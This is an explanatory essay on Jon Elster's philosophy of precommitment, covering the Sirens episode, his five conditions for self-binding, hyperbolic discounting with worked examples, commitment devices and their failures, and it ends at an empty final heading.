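# Jon Elster's Ulysses and the Sirens: the philosophy of precommitment

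## The Sirens story and Elster's definition of self-binding

Precommitment, or self-binding, means changing the circumstances of one's own later choice in advance to make a particular decision more likely. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *Egonomics, or the art of self-management*, collected household examples, such as people putting the alarm clock across the room so that they have to get out of bed to silence it, or asking a friend to police their smoking. The Norwegian philosopher and social scientist Jon Elster gave the idea its best-known treatment in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). He returned to it in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), where he withdrew his earlier suggestion that societies bind themselves through constitutions.

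Having fewer options or less knowledge is sometimes better, and Elster calls the study of such cases constraint theory. These cases are exceptions. Most people would rather have more money and more options, as Elster observes in *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), the first chapter of the later book, and a person who throws an option away seems only to lose by it. The most famous exception is in Homer.

### The episode

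In book 12 of Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus tells the story himself. (Elster uses his Roman name, Ulysses.) The goddess Circe warns him that anyone who comes near the Sirens unawares and hears them never gets home to his wife and children. They sit singing in a meadow, surrounded by a great heap of dead men's bones. She tells him to row past and plug his men's ears with wax. If he wants to listen himself, the crew should bind him hand and foot, upright against the mast, and tie him with more rope if he begs them to let him go.

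Ulysses passes this on to the crew but changes one detail. Circe had said he could listen if he wished, and he tells them she ordered it. Near the island the wind drops, so the men furl the sail and row. Ulysses cuts up a round of wax, kneads it until it softens in the sun, and plugs the men's ears with it. They then tie him up. The Sirens call to him by name and promise him knowledge of everything that happened at Troy and everything that happens on earth. He wants to go to them, and signals with his eyebrows for the men to untie him. They keep rowing, but Perimedes and Eurylochus get up and tighten the ropes. The men take out the wax and release him only when the song is out of hearing.

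It is easy to see why this story became the standard image for commitment devices, the arrangements (such as a locked account, a penalty or a delay) that bind a person. Ulysses knows in advance that he will want the wrong thing, and he acts while he is still calm. The ropes hold even when he later orders his release, because he has told his crew beforehand to ignore him, and they stay on only as long as the danger lasts. Wax in his own ears would have kept him just as safe, but he chose the ropes so that he could enjoy the song, a pleasure the rowers had to do without. The rowers did not bind themselves, since it was Ulysses who stopped their ears.

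### Forerunners

People noticed self-binding long before anyone had a theory of it. In *On Anger*, the Roman philosopher Seneca says that Julius Caesar, after winning the civil war, found letters to his rival Pompey from men who had opposed Caesar or stayed neutral, and burned them so that they couldn't make him angry. Seneca also mentions drinkers who tell their servants to take them away from the party, and people who know how they behave when ill and tell others not to obey them then, much as Ulysses told his crew not to untie him if he begged them to.

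The theory came from economics. Robert Strotz began a 1956 article on consumer behaviour with the Sirens episode. The psychologist George Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, credits Strotz with first tracing the need for commitment to the way people discount delayed rewards. Unless the value of a reward falls at a constant rate with delay, the plan a person prefers today may not be the one they prefer tomorrow, even if nothing unforeseen happens. Alfred Marshall had noticed earlier that the poor bought coal and alcohol in small retail amounts when keeping a stock at home would have been cheaper, but he did not have Strotz's explanation. Schelling, also in 1956, analysed how a negotiator can gain by giving up options. Ainslie added experimental work in the 1970s and the idea of hyperbolic discounting, in which preferences reverse as a reward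 comes near. Schelling (1980) also used the Sirens story in *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command*, which has Circe's instructions as an epigraph and then immediately discusses New Year's resolutions about smoking.

Elster made no great claim to novelty. Christina Rothwell (2025) notes in *Ulysses Rebound* that he credited Strotz and Ainslie with the foundations of the subject and described his own project as "a first step toward a synthesis". His main addition was a philosophical account of what kind of agent Ulysses is.

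### Being weak and knowing it

Weakness of will, which the Greeks called *akrasia*, is acting against one's own judgement of what is best. In *Rationalité et sciences sociales*, Elster (2006) begins a set of lectures on the subject with two classical statements. Ovid's Medea sees the good, approves of it and does the bad, and Paul, in his letter to the Romans, complains that he does the evil he does not want.

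Ulysses expects to be in Medea's position and prepares for it. Elster calls this condition imperfect rationality, and describes the predicament as "being weak and knowing it". A fully rational man would not need the ropes, because he could listen to the song, judge that the island meant death, and sail on. A man at the mercy of his desires would never think of asking for them. Ulysses reaches the same end as the rational man indirectly, by treating his own future conduct as one more fact about the voyage, like the wind, and planning around it. Asking for the ropes is therefore reasonable, given that he cannot rely on himself to resist the song.

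The Sirens story is a slightly awkward example because the song is a kind of magic. Rothwell remarks that Ulysses may not be able to think rationally at all under its spell, whereas a smoker who wants a cigarette can think perfectly well and lights up anyway. The smoker is a more useful example for Elster, who wants to explain ordinary weakness of will.

### The five conditions

In 1979 Elster set out five conditions that a definition of self-binding should respect, rather than giving a one-sentence definition (pages 39 to 47 of the book). In these conditions, t1 is the time of binding, t2 is the time of temptation, and the feasible set is the set of options open to the agent at a given time.

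1. The agent carries out one decision at t1 in order to raise the probability of carrying out another at t2.
2. If the act at t1 alters the options available at t2, the new feasible set does not include the old one.
3. The act at t1 sets up a causal process in the external world.
4. The act at t1 meets less resistance than the decision at t2 would have met without it.
5. The act at t1 is a commission, not an omission.

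Ulysses meets every condition in the definition. He has his men tie him up so that he will sail past the Sirens, and this removes going ashore from his options. The ropes are a physical restraint outside his mind. Standing against a mast in a calm sea is much easier than resisting the Sirens would be. He also binds himself by acting, not by failing to act.

The first condition is that a person must act with the purpose of binding herself. Rothwell gives the example of a smoker who leaves her cigarettes at home by mistake. She does not smoke that afternoon, and may be glad of it, but she has not bound herself, because she did not leave them there in order to abstain. If she had, she would have precommitted, even though the afternoon would have looked the same from outside.

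For an act to count as self-binding, Elster requires that at least one option in the old feasible set, F, be missing from the new one, F′. Saving part of this month's pay postpones a pleasure but doesn't count, because the saver can buy next month whatever he could have bought anyway, and more. F′ may also contain new options, and people often misread the condition on this point. Bruno Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, takes Elster to require that F′ be a proper subset of F, containing some of the old options and no others. He objects that this excludes a man who goes to an evening lecture to avoid passing a bar where his friends will call him in. The man has surely committed himself, but Elster's wording does include him, because he has lost the option of the bar, even though he has gained the lecture.

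The tempting act also doesn't have to become impossible. Before a smoker tells her friends that she is quitting, she can smoke in peace or abstain. Afterward, she can still smoke, but she has lost the option Elster describes as "Continue to smoke without any sarcastic comments". F′ therefore lacks one member of F, which satisfies the condition. Rothwell at first reads the condition more strictly, saying that a commitment which leaves the act feasible is reversible and so no commitment. She later builds on this same passage to argue that critics of precommitment think of every bond as a physical restraint, like a rope. But if options are described finely enough, almost any act removes one, so on Elster's reading this condition can't exclude very much by itself, and the definition has to rely mostly on the other four.

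The condition on resistance explains why a weak person can manage the binding. Suppose that quitting outright takes ten units of effort and the smoker can muster six. A year of self-discipline at the gym to build up willpower might also take ten, which would leave her no better off. Telling her friends might take four, and she can do that. (A measure that took eight would satisfy Elster's condition and still be beyond her, so the condition is necessary for success but not sufficient.) Verbeek thinks the requirement is irrelevant, since an act can cut off options however much effort it takes. He is right about what restricts a set of options, but Elster is describing a remedy for weakness, which is no use to someone too weak to carry it out. Elster applied the point to physical barriers too. A long walk in the mountains puts cigarettes out of reach, but such measures usually require too great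 a sacrifice, and he ranked changes to the reward, such as telling friends, among the most important strategies.

Elster says least about the exclusion of omissions, and admits that the line between acts and omissions is hard to draw. He excludes omissions because a person's preference for staying in a state is poor evidence that he would have freely entered it from the other states open to him. He has upbringing in mind. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin had suggested that parents may use their power only so far as the child will eventually see that they were right. Elster answers that almost any education could justify itself in this way, by producing adults who approve of it. Not rebelling against one's parents is therefore not self-binding. But a smoker who stops buying cigarettes could also be described as merely omitting to shop, so a smoker who throws the packet into the river is a safer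 example of self-binding.

### Can a decision bind by itself?

That leaves the smoker who simply resolves to quit. He decides now in order to abstain later, and the condition on feasible sets does not apply because his options do not change. Resolving is easy enough, and it is an act rather than an omission. The only condition he fails is the one requiring a causal process in the external world, so for Elster he has made a decision to decide and has not bound himself.

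The requirement is unclear when the binding depends on another person. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whom Rothwell discusses, asks about the drinker who gives his car keys to a friend. The friend holds on to the keys because of a promise and a belief that keeping it is right, and another person's judgement hardly seems a causal mechanism. Rothwell replies that the drinker handed over the keys precisely to put the matter beyond his control. One can add that Ulysses relied on his crew as well as the rope. If Perimedes and Eurylochus had felt sorry for him, he would have gone ashore, so if other people's judgement does not count as part of the external world, Elster's title example does not meet the requirement.

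Verbeek's main objection uses a modern version of the story. Ulysses leaves his office in Troy and must pass a bar called the Sirens on his way home to Penelope in the suburb of Ithaca. He prefers to go home, but foresees that when his friends call out he will prefer the bar. His judgement will have changed by then, so he will not be acting against it, as a weak-willed man does. According to Verbeek, Elster still treats this like a case of weakness and recommends a device, such as another route home, because he holds that what people prefer is what they choose when offered the choice. On that view nobody can choose against a present preference, so only a change in the options will get Ulysses home. Verbeek thinks that Ulysses' decision to go home is part of what makes it right for him to walk on, and that Elster leaves this out.

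The argument draws on Michael Bratman's theory of plans. People have little time and make mistakes under pressure, so they settle some questions early and do not reopen them without new information. A plan would be useless if they constantly reconsidered it. Once Ulysses has decided at the office not to enter the bar, he still can, but it is no longer rational, because he had reason to trust his judgement at the office over his judgement at the door. Verbeek calls this rational commitment, as opposed to causal commitment, which uses means such as ropes and detours. Not every foreseen change of mind calls for rational commitment. An eleven-year-old who finds girls disgusting and expects to think otherwise at sixteen should not make a vow, because he has no reason to think his judgement will be worse by then.

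Critics call this bootstrapping, and ask how a person can create a reason to do something merely by deciding to do it. Verbeek accepts that people sometimes can. A mother with one treat and two children decides that Peter gets it on heads and Jane on tails. The coin lands tails. Neither child deserves the treat more than before, but her decision has created a reason to give it to Jane, because giving it to Peter would now be unfair. The example is persuasive about fairness between two children, but it is less clear that it applies to a man alone on a pavement, who has nobody to be unfair to. Verbeek also grants that the reasons in Ulysses' case may simply be that his judgement is poorer at the door.

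Elster distrusts resolutions because he doubts that they work. People turn to precommitment because they have already tried deciding, often many times, and "present failure will predict future failure". Luca Ferrero's *Three Ways of Spilling Ink Tomorrow* raises the related worry that untying one's hands mentally is no harder than tying them was. Verbeek concedes that a person who expects to be unable to act on his best reasons, or on his earlier decision, should take causal measures. Verbeek and Elster are largely answering different questions. Verbeek explains why Ulysses would be at fault if he went into the bar after deciding not to. Elster wants to know how to keep him out, and if Ulysses has a record of going in, showing that he would be at fault doesn't help with that.

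Ainslie is harder for Elster to answer, because he thinks resolutions can enforce themselves through the same mechanism Elster cites against them. A smoker who sees that failing today predicts failing tomorrow is betting his whole future of not smoking on whether he resists today's cigarette. Elster knew of such private side bets and listed them among the answers to weakness of will, but he left them outside self-binding because nothing external enforces them. Ainslie cites an experiment by Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello (2001), in which far more students chose larger, later sums of money over smaller, earlier ones when they made five such choices at once than when they expected to make them one at a time. This supports the idea that people are more patient about a series of choices than about each choice alone. But the students who chose all at once had no chance to reconsider, so the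 result does not show that a private resolution survives repeated temptation.

Homer also gives an example of this later in the same book. Ulysses makes his crew swear not to touch the cattle of the sun god Helios, and they keep the oath as long as their grain and wine last. After a month of contrary winds, Eurylochus, who had tightened Ulysses' ropes, argues that drowning is better than starving. The men slaughter the best of the herd, and Zeus destroys the ship. Verbeek could fairly say that the men had new grounds for reconsidering, since the food had run out. But the cattle had been grazing near the ship throughout, and the oath had not put them out of reach.

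## Why people bind themselves and the devices they use

Some savers put money into a Christmas club, an account that pays no interest and allows no withdrawals before Christmas. This looks like a mistake, because they could leave the money in an ordinary account until Christmas and earn interest. In the standard case, having more options is never worse, because a person can ignore the extra ones.

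This reasoning assumes that the person who chooses later will choose what she thinks best now. But club members, as Elster (2007) points out in *Explaining Social Behavior*, expect that they would change their minds and withdraw the money if it were in an ordinary account. The reasoning also assumes that nobody else will behave differently because she has the option. That is often false in a war or a negotiation, where an opponent may press harder against someone who is able to give way. If either assumption fails, a person can gain by having fewer options.

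### Reasons and devices

In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) describes the main analytical idea of the first essay as a distinction between reasons for precommitment and devices for it. The reason is what a person wants protection from, which for Ulysses was the Sirens' song. His device was the rope. *Ulysses Revisited* lists four reasons: passion, preference change and two varieties of time-inconsistency.

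Elster uses "passion" to cover drunkenness, craving and psychosis as well as strong emotion. One of his literary examples is the heroine of Madame de Lafayette's *La Princesse de Clèves*, who leaves the court so that she won't give in to the duc de Nemours. She stays away even after her husband's death frees her to marry.

Preference change is usually slower, and the person may be calm throughout. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster discusses variations on the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a Russian nobleman. The young man will inherit large estates and wants to give them to the peasants, but he expects his ideals to fade, so he signs a document now that will give the land away. Angry people can also try to protect their decisions from their calmer future selves. After the Second World War, many Belgians wanted quick trials for collaborators because they remembered that public demand for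 severe sentences had faded after the First. Elster thinks this is much less common than binding oneself against passion. It is also harder to defend, since the angry person is not obviously the better judge.

Time-inconsistency means that a person no longer wants to carry out a plan when the time comes, though nothing unforeseen has happened. Strotz traced one kind to discounting, and a perfectly rational person would never have it. The second kind, strategic time-inconsistency, could easily affect even a perfectly rational person. It arises because someone can benefit from making a threat or promise but not from carrying it out, so other people don't believe it.

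### How a preference reverses

Suppose a person can have a reward of 10 at time 5 or a reward of 30 at time 10. If she discounts exponentially, each period of delay cuts a reward's value by the same proportion. With a discount factor of 0.9 per period, the larger reward is worth about 1.77 times as much as the smaller one both when she makes her plan and when the smaller one is due, so she never changes her mind.

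Under hyperbolic discounting, one unit of reward at a delay of *t* periods has a present value of 1/(1 + *kt*), where a larger *k* means that a person cares less about the future. If *k* = 1 and she can have either 10 units at time 5 or 30 units at time 10, the smaller reward is worth 10/6, or 1.67, at the start and the larger one 30/11, or 2.73, so she plans to wait. Her preference switches at time 3.5, when both are worth 4, and at time 4 the smaller reward is worth 5 and the larger one 4.29. The extra five periods of waiting matter less at the start, when they raise the divisor from 6 to 11, than when the smaller reward is available at once and they raise it from 1 to 6.

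Elster's everyday example is a man who rings his dentist on 1 March to make an appointment for 1 April, then rings again on 30 March to cancel, pretending to have a funeral to attend. Elster objects to hyperbolic discounting because it leads the man to defeat his own plans; he does not think it irrational in itself to care little about the future. In *Coda*, the closing chapter of *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) puts smokers who want to quit and people who ought to save for old age in the same position, and quotes the prayer "Give me chastity and continence, but not yet."

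### The wine and the dentist

Knowing about this tendency does not always help. Elster imagines someone with a bottle of wine that improves for two years and then declines. Drinking it gives a pleasure of 2.75 in the first year, 5 in the second and 9 in the third. With present values of 1/(1 + *t*), the choice looks like this:

| Drink the wine in | Pleasure at the time | Value seen from year one | Value seen from year two |
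|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 2.75 | 2.75 | – |
| Year two | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Year three | 9 | 3 | 4.5 |

In year one, a naive drinker thinks waiting until year three is worth most, so he puts the bottle away. In year two, drinking it is worth 5 to him and waiting another year is worth 4.5, so he drinks it. A sophisticated drinker knows how he discounts, so he foresees that he wouldn't wait past year two. That leaves a choice between drinking the bottle now, which is worth 2.75 to him, and drinking it next year, which is worth 2.5, so he opens it at once.

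Elster concludes that it can be better to be naive. He compares the sophisticated drinker to alcoholics who reason that they will give in anyway, so they might as well do it right away. Whether the naive man does better depends on when the pleasure is valued. He gets a pleasure of 5 instead of 2.75, but in year one he valued that 5 at only 2.5. The sophisticated man makes the best choice open to him by the standard he holds when he chooses.

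Neither the naive nor the sophisticated drinker gets the mature wine. Elster's remedy is to ask the seller to store it. If the seller will not release the bottle early, the arrangement secures a present value of 3 instead of 2.75, so the sophisticated drinker should be willing to pay up to 0.25 for it today. The naive drinker would pay nothing, because he expects to wait anyway.

Besides refusing to release the wine early, the seller has at least three other ways to counter the same weakness. In year two the drinker prefers the wine now by only 0.5, so a fee for early release would stop him if it outweighed that difference. A bonus for waiting would also work if it raised the third-year pleasure above 10, because half of that is more than 5. Or the seller could require a year's notice. The drinker would have to give notice in year one, when he still wants to wait, and by year two it would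 be too late to get the bottle before year three.

With unpleasant tasks, foresight alone can be enough. Elster gives the same numbers to a visit to the dentist, which will hurt 2.75 today, 5 tomorrow or 9 the day after. Seen from today, these pains count as 2.75, 2.5 and 3, so the naive patient plans to go tomorrow. When tomorrow comes, he compares a pain of 5 with the next day's 9, which then counts as 4.5, so he puts the visit off again and goes on the most painful day. The sophisticated patient foresees this second delay, and since 2.75 is less than 3, he goes today. Foresight makes both the drinker and the patient act at once, so the drinker has his wine too early but the patient avoids the greater pain. The patient could still gain 0.25 by today's reckoning if he bound himself to go tomorrow, but he would only delay the visit by a day and suffer more when it came.

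### Fitting the device to the reason

Someone who discounts hyperbolically can still weigh costs and benefits when making a choice, so a modest penalty or reward may change what they choose. People who keep dropping out of exercise classes could pay a fitness centre twice the normal fee in advance and get part of it back each time they attend. Elster says this would work "in theory at least". A high-interest savings account with a charge for early withdrawal also combines a reward and a penalty.

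Passion is harder to deter with penalties. Elster observes that strong emotion can make people discount the future more heavily, and that in their hurry they may overlook some consequences. A penalty that arrives next month may therefore have no effect. Charles de Gaulle set himself a more immediate penalty by telling all his friends that he had quit smoking, so that he would be embarrassed as soon as they saw him with a cigarette. The drug disulfiram imposes an even more immediate one, since it makes anyone taking it violently ill if they drink alcohol. It also imposes a delay, because a drinker has to stop taking it for two days before he can drink safely.

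Delay ought to be the best device against emotion, since most emotions fade quickly. A person can lock up liquor in a safe with a timer, but Elster finds few examples of people using delays against their own passions, and suggests that they may lack the technology. One exception is covenant marriage, which Arkansas, Arizona and Louisiana offer. Couples who choose it typically have to live apart for two years, instead of six months, before they can divorce. Fewer than 1 per cent of marrying couples choose it. Lack of technology can't explain that figure, because the device is available. Couples about to marry may not expect to need it, much as the naive drinker sees no point in paying for storage.

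Unlike these devices, avoiding cues stops the desire from arising. Former heroin addicts stay away from the places where they used to take the drug, and former gamblers learn not to go to a casino even to watch. Caesar's burning of Pompey's letters is another example.

Two people who eat too much dessert may therefore need different restaurants. The first starts craving dessert when he sees the cakes, so he should choose a restaurant that has no dessert trolley and makes him order from the menu. The second discounts hyperbolically. Before dinner he would rather skip dessert, but once he has finished his main course, dessert is only minutes away and he wants it. He should choose a restaurant where he has to order dessert at the start of the meal.

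If the two men swapped restaurants, neither device would be reliable. Ordering early would not help the first man if he saw the trolley on his way in, and the second, who wants dessert because it is near in time, could order it just as easily from a menu if the trolley were hidden. Elster says that both devices guard against the closeness of a temptation, in space for one man and in time for the other. In practice, it can be hard to know which problem one has, since overeating, gambling and addiction can involve both. Elster accepts that it may be hard to tell whether discounting or something else has reversed a preference.

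### Bundling

Elster describes a device he calls bunching or bundling, which means treating one choice as if it settled a whole series. He used to cycle home up a steep hill, and halfway up he would think of walking that day and cycling again the next. He stayed on the bike by asking himself why the next day would be any different, and whether getting off now meant he would get off every day.

His figures show how it can work without any change in the rewards. Someone can take a small reward of 3 now or a large reward of 10 three periods later. The large one has a present value of 10/4, or 2.5, so he takes the 3. Now suppose he will face the same choice again, with the small reward at time 6 and the large one at time 9. Taking the small reward both times has a total present value of 3 + 3/7, or 3.43. Taking the large reward both times is worth 10/4 + 10/10, or 3.5, so he should now wait,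 though the margin is narrow. Adding the second choice changes the result because both its rewards are far off, where hyperbolic discounting favours the larger one.

Taking the small reward now and the large one next time would be worth 3 + 1, or 4, which beats both other options, so bundling works only if the person believes he can't take this mixed course. Sometimes he has grounds for believing this, as when cycling today keeps his legs strong enough to cycle tomorrow. Otherwise Elster regards the belief as magical thinking, because if the man could stay on the bike today, he can stay on it tomorrow whatever he does now. Elster still finds the reasoning compelling, and describes it as using one form of irrationality to fight another. Ainslie's view of resolutions gives the cyclist more reason for his belief, since what he does today is some of the best evidence he has about tomorrow.

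Private rules of this kind tend to work best when they are absolute. Immanuel Kant's rule of one pipe after breakfast, for example, didn't stop him from buying bigger and bigger pipes over the years. But absolute rules can become absurd. Elster imagines someone walking five miles through a blizzard to buy a toothbrush because he has sworn never to miss a night of brushing his teeth.

The 1979 definition excludes bundling, as it excludes a private resolution, because nothing outside the cyclist's mind has changed. In 2007 Elster still reserves "precommitment" for devices outside the mind, but he is more optimistic about what bundling can achieve. He thinks bundling and precommitment probably both matter more in practice than the kind of foresight that leads the patient to go to the dentist.

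### Threats, promises and burnt bridges

The two generals in another of Elster's examples have no weakness to overcome. The first can retreat from the border, in which case each side gets 3. If he invades, the second general can fight, which leaves both with 1, or give up some territory, which gives the invader 4 and himself 2. The second general would like to deter the invasion by threatening to fight. But once he has been invaded, he does better by giving up territory, which gets him 2 instead of 1. The first general can work this out, so he ignores the threat and invades.

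The second general can improve his position by making it impossible for himself to concede. He might burn the bridges behind his army, or build a machine that launches a nuclear attack automatically if the enemy crosses the border. The first general now has to choose between 3 for retreating and 1 for invading, and he retreats. By losing an option, the second general gets 3 instead of 2. This deters the first general only if he knows that the second can't concede, whereas throwing away cigarettes can help a smoker quit even if nobody else knows.

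Promises have the same problem. When the Chinese government introduced market reforms in agriculture, it promised farmers fifteen-year leases so that they would invest in the land. Many farmers did not believe the promise and spent their profits on consumption, because nothing could hold an autocratic government to its word. Binding can also turn into a contest. A union may build up a strike fund to make its threat to strike believable, while the employer builds up stocks of goods to outlast a strike. If both do this, the money may be wasted.

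People can use the same device for different reasons. A commander may burn his bridges to convince the enemy that he will fight, or because he fears that he or his soldiers will run away. According to Elster, Hernán Cortés destroyed all but one of his ships to show the enemy that his troops could not flee, which also let the sailors serve as extra infantry. Elster warns that the benefits of such an act don't reveal its motive. To classify it, one has to know what the commander intended.

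Anger can be a reason for binding oneself, as it was for Caesar, but it can also be a device. Suppose the second general is known for his temper, and revenge would be worth more than 1 to him. Once invaded, he would rather fight than concede, so the first general retreats and the second gets his 3 without fighting.

Experiments with the ultimatum game suggest that people take other people's anger into account. One player proposes how to divide ten dollars, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Responders usually turn down two dollars or less, although someone who cared only about money would accept even one dollar. Proposers typically offer about four. They offer much less when the other player can't refuse, so kindness can't fully explain their offers.

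These responders did not become indignant in order to get a better offer, though, so they do not meet Elster's first condition, which requires that purpose. Someone who deliberately works himself up before a negotiation comes closer to binding himself. Richard Nixon reportedly cultivated an erratic manner so that the Soviet leaders would think him capable of acting against American interests if they provoked him. If he was only pretending, he had not bound himself, and the tactic depended on the Soviet leaders not finding out.

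### Artists and their constraints

The third essay in *Ulysses Unbound* is about artists, who may want fewer options because too many make it hard to choose. Elster describes artists as choosing constraints, then making choices within them, and often going back to revise the constraints. He distinguishes chosen constraints from imposed ones, and Robert Hasegawa (2022), in *Creating with Constraints*, repeats his example of black-and-white film, which early film-makers had to use and later ones could choose for effect. The three-minute limit of the 78 rpm record may have helped Count Basie by making his pieces denser, but he did not choose the limit, so he was not binding himself. Georges Perec chose his own constraint when he wrote a novel without the letter *e*, though only his resolve kept him to it. Constraints can also become too tight. Elster suspects that Stendhal never finished *Lucien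 Leuwen* because the story so far had left him no plausible way to reunite the lovers. Murray Smith (2024), in *Artistic Freedom Realised*, concludes that artists do best in a "sweet zone" between too many options and too few.

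## When binding oneself fails or is unwise

The poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge, who was addicted to opium, hired a man to keep him out of druggists' shops by force. When the man blocked a doorway with his arm, Coleridge told him that a shocking emergency had arisen, that his past instructions no longer mattered, and that he would have good grounds to sue for assault and battery unless the man let him through. Elster tells the story in *Explaining Social Behavior* to show that helpers must be independent of the person they restrain. Coleridge still employed the man, so he could take back his instructions whenever he liked.

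Mao Zedong told his staff to ignore any orders he gave after taking sleeping pills. Once, after taking them, he told an aide to invite the American table tennis team to China. The aide asked whether his words counted. Mao said they did, and to be quick, because "otherwise there won't be time". The invitation began relations between China and the United States, so it is hard to wish that the aide had obeyed the earlier order. But the aide could not have known that would happen, and the only assurance that the new order counted came from Mao after he had taken the pills.

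Independence isn't enough if the helper is free to give in. Norwegian law lets people commit themselves irreversibly to three weeks in a psychiatric institution, but it gives doctors only the right, not the duty, to keep them there. Elster thinks this is why the system does not work. He suggests that patients should be able to sue a hospital that releases them early at their own request. The threat of a lawsuit would give doctors a reason to stick to the patient's first request.

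Missouri's scheme for compulsive gamblers is stricter. Since 1996, they have been able to ban themselves for life from the state's riverboat casinos. A gambler who boards one anyway risks a criminal trespass charge, and the casino must refuse to pay her any winnings. She has little reason to try, since she can still lose money but can't win any.

Some devices need no helper once in place, but people can still try to remove them. In *Precommitment Devices*, the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser (2021) discusses implants that release naltrexone, a drug that blocks the effects of opioids, over several months. She cites press reports that some patients in Australia tried to cut the implants out themselves. Researchers in a Russian trial used the consent form to warn participants against this and to tell them to make an appointment if they wanted the implant removed.

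### Leaving a way out

Getting out of a commitment takes longer if it requires an appointment than if it requires only a knife, and the delay can make the commitment stronger. Elster's best example is a cocaine addiction clinic in Denver that invited doctors to write a letter to the State Board of Medical Examiners, confessing to drug use and asking the board to revoke their licences. The clinic kept the letter and mailed it if the doctor tested positive for cocaine.

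A doctor who wanted to leave the arrangement had to submit a notarised declaration and wait two weeks to get his letter back. If he changed his mind in that time, the declaration lapsed, and he had to give another two weeks' notice to try again. Many patients gave notice, but all of them withdrew it before the two weeks were up.

The delay helps to distinguish a craving from a real change of mind. Someone who wants the letter back in order to take cocaine has to go on wanting it for two weeks, and will probably have calmer days in between, while someone who has decided on reflection that the arrangement is a mistake can wait. Without the delay, a doctor could have collected his letter in the morning and taken cocaine that afternoon, but fewer doctors might have signed if they could never withdraw. Elster doesn't report the number of patients or a comparison group, so it is hard to separate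 the effect of the delay from that of the fear of losing a licence.

Exits also matter because circumstances change. In the wine example, a stored bottle had a present value of 3 and drinking it at once was worth 2.75. Suppose storage has a probability *p* of turning out to be worthless, perhaps because the seller goes bankrupt or the drinker falls ill and has to give up wine. Binding is then worth 3(1 − *p*) on average, which is more than 2.75 only if *p* is below 1/12, or about 8 per cent. At a risk of 10 per cent, for example, binding is worth 2.70, so he should open the bottle now.

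Suppose the contract has an exit that lets him recover 1.5 if things go wrong. Binding is then worth 3 − 1.5*p*, so it is worthwhile as long as *p* is below 1/6. Recovering half the value doubles the risk he can accept, provided he can't use the exit when he is merely tempted. The limits are low because binding gained him only 0.25. Ulysses had far more at stake. If going to the Sirens is worth nothing to him, binding himself is the better choice unless it is certain to go wrong.

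Binding can also go wrong when its purpose is to influence other people. Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, distinguishes this strategic precommitment from the non-strategic kind. The general who burns his bridges gets a payoff of 3 if the enemy retreats, instead of the 2 he would get by giving up territory. But if the enemy invades anyway, because he hasn't heard that the bridges were burned or doesn't believe it, both sides fight and the general gets 1. If this happens with probability *q*, burning the bridges has an expected payoff of 3 − 2*q*, which is better than 2 only if *q* is below one half.

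### Choosing a commitment that is too weak

Two field experiments in the Philippines tested how ordinary savers use commitment devices. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin surveyed 1,777 current and former clients of a bank and offered a random 710 of them a new account. The account locked up their money until a date they chose or until they had saved an amount they chose, and it paid no extra interest. Clients could withdraw early in a few kinds of emergency if they had proof, such as a hospital bill.

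Of the 710, 202 opened the account (28.4 per cent). Women whose survey answers showed more impatience about the present than about the future were more likely to open one, as expected if they were hyperbolic discounters who knew it. After a year, average savings among everyone offered the account, including the majority who declined it, had grown by 81 percentage points more than in the control group. These results are good evidence that some people want to be bound and that binding makes them save, but weaker evidence that they were better off, since the experiment measured savings and not what people gave up to save.

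In *When Commitment Fails* (2020), Anett John offered low-income people an account with regular instalments, and let them choose both the savings plan and the penalty for missing it. Average savings again rose a great deal, but 55 per cent of those who took the account defaulted and lost money. John attributes this to their choosing penalties too small to overcome their self-control problems. People who seemed fully aware of their tendency to put the present first were less likely to open the account, and less likely to default if they did, perhaps because they could see that the penalty wouldn't stop them.

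The wine example shows how a weak penalty can be worse than none. Only a fee of more than 0.5 would stop the drinker in year two. If he underestimates his impatience and agrees to a fee of 0.3, then in year two drinking the wine is still worth 4.7 to him, compared with 4.5 for waiting, so he drinks it. Without the contract he would have drunk it on the same day and saved the 0.3. Elster's remedy therefore requires a person to know roughly how weak he is, not just that he is weak.

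### Rules that do more harm than the temptation

Private rules also carry risks, even though they are free and a person can drop them at any time. A rule that depends on bundling, where each choice stands for a whole series, works by making every exception look like a disaster, which is why Elster's toothbrush owner walks through the blizzard. Elster adds that some people build elaborate systems in which breaking one rule predicts breaking the others. This raises the stakes further, and he thinks the prediction is usually wrong, because people's behaviour is much less consistent across situations than they suppose.

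Looser rules have the opposite problem. People who resolve not to drink before dinner may start having dinner earlier and earlier, and those who drink wine only in restaurants may start dining out more. James Boswell wrote of Samuel Johnson that he could refrain but could not "use moderately", and Elster suspects many people are like this. "Never" may be the only rule they can keep. Nobody can give up eating, though, which may be why private rules work less well against obesity than against addictions.

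Elster, using Freud's terms, warns that the superego's rigid control of impulses could do more damage than the impulses themselves. Ainslie (1999), in a chapter for a volume that Elster co-edited, lists the worsening of addiction among the dangers of willpower. His account of resolutions suggests one way this could happen. If a smoker believes that all his future abstinence depends on refusing today's cigarette, then once he smokes it he has little left to protect by refusing a second.

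### When the impassioned self does the binding

Elster's 2003 article discusses the traditional claim that people precommit by making a calm decision now to prevent one made in passion later. This fits Ulysses, who was calm when he gave his orders, but not the Belgians who, expecting their anger to fade, wanted quick trials for collaborators. Elster also doubts that it fits constitution-makers, who often work in times of high passion.

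People can also do something irreversible in a moment of passion without thinking about their later selves. Elster's example is young people who join a guerrilla movement out of enthusiasm and then find that they can't leave. By his definition, they have bound themselves only if they joined in order to make leaving impossible, though the result is much the same for them either way.

Delay protects people in this position too. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, more Americans expressed interest in joining the army, but enlistment did not rise. Elster suggests that when people have to wait before acting on a decision, the emotion may fade before they act. Governments use the same principle when they make people wait before buying a gun or getting married, or let them cancel a purchase within a few days. Elster classes these measures as state paternalism, because the people who have to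 wait did not ask to.

Sometimes a person makes a better decision when emotional than when calm, and would be wise to bind the calmer self. A gambler may resolve to stop because she feels guilty about her family, then go back to the casino when the guilt wears off. A patient may agree to take medicine every day because he is frightened, then lose interest as the fear fades. Elster mentions both as ways in which good decisions unravel.

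### Which Ulysses should the crew trust?

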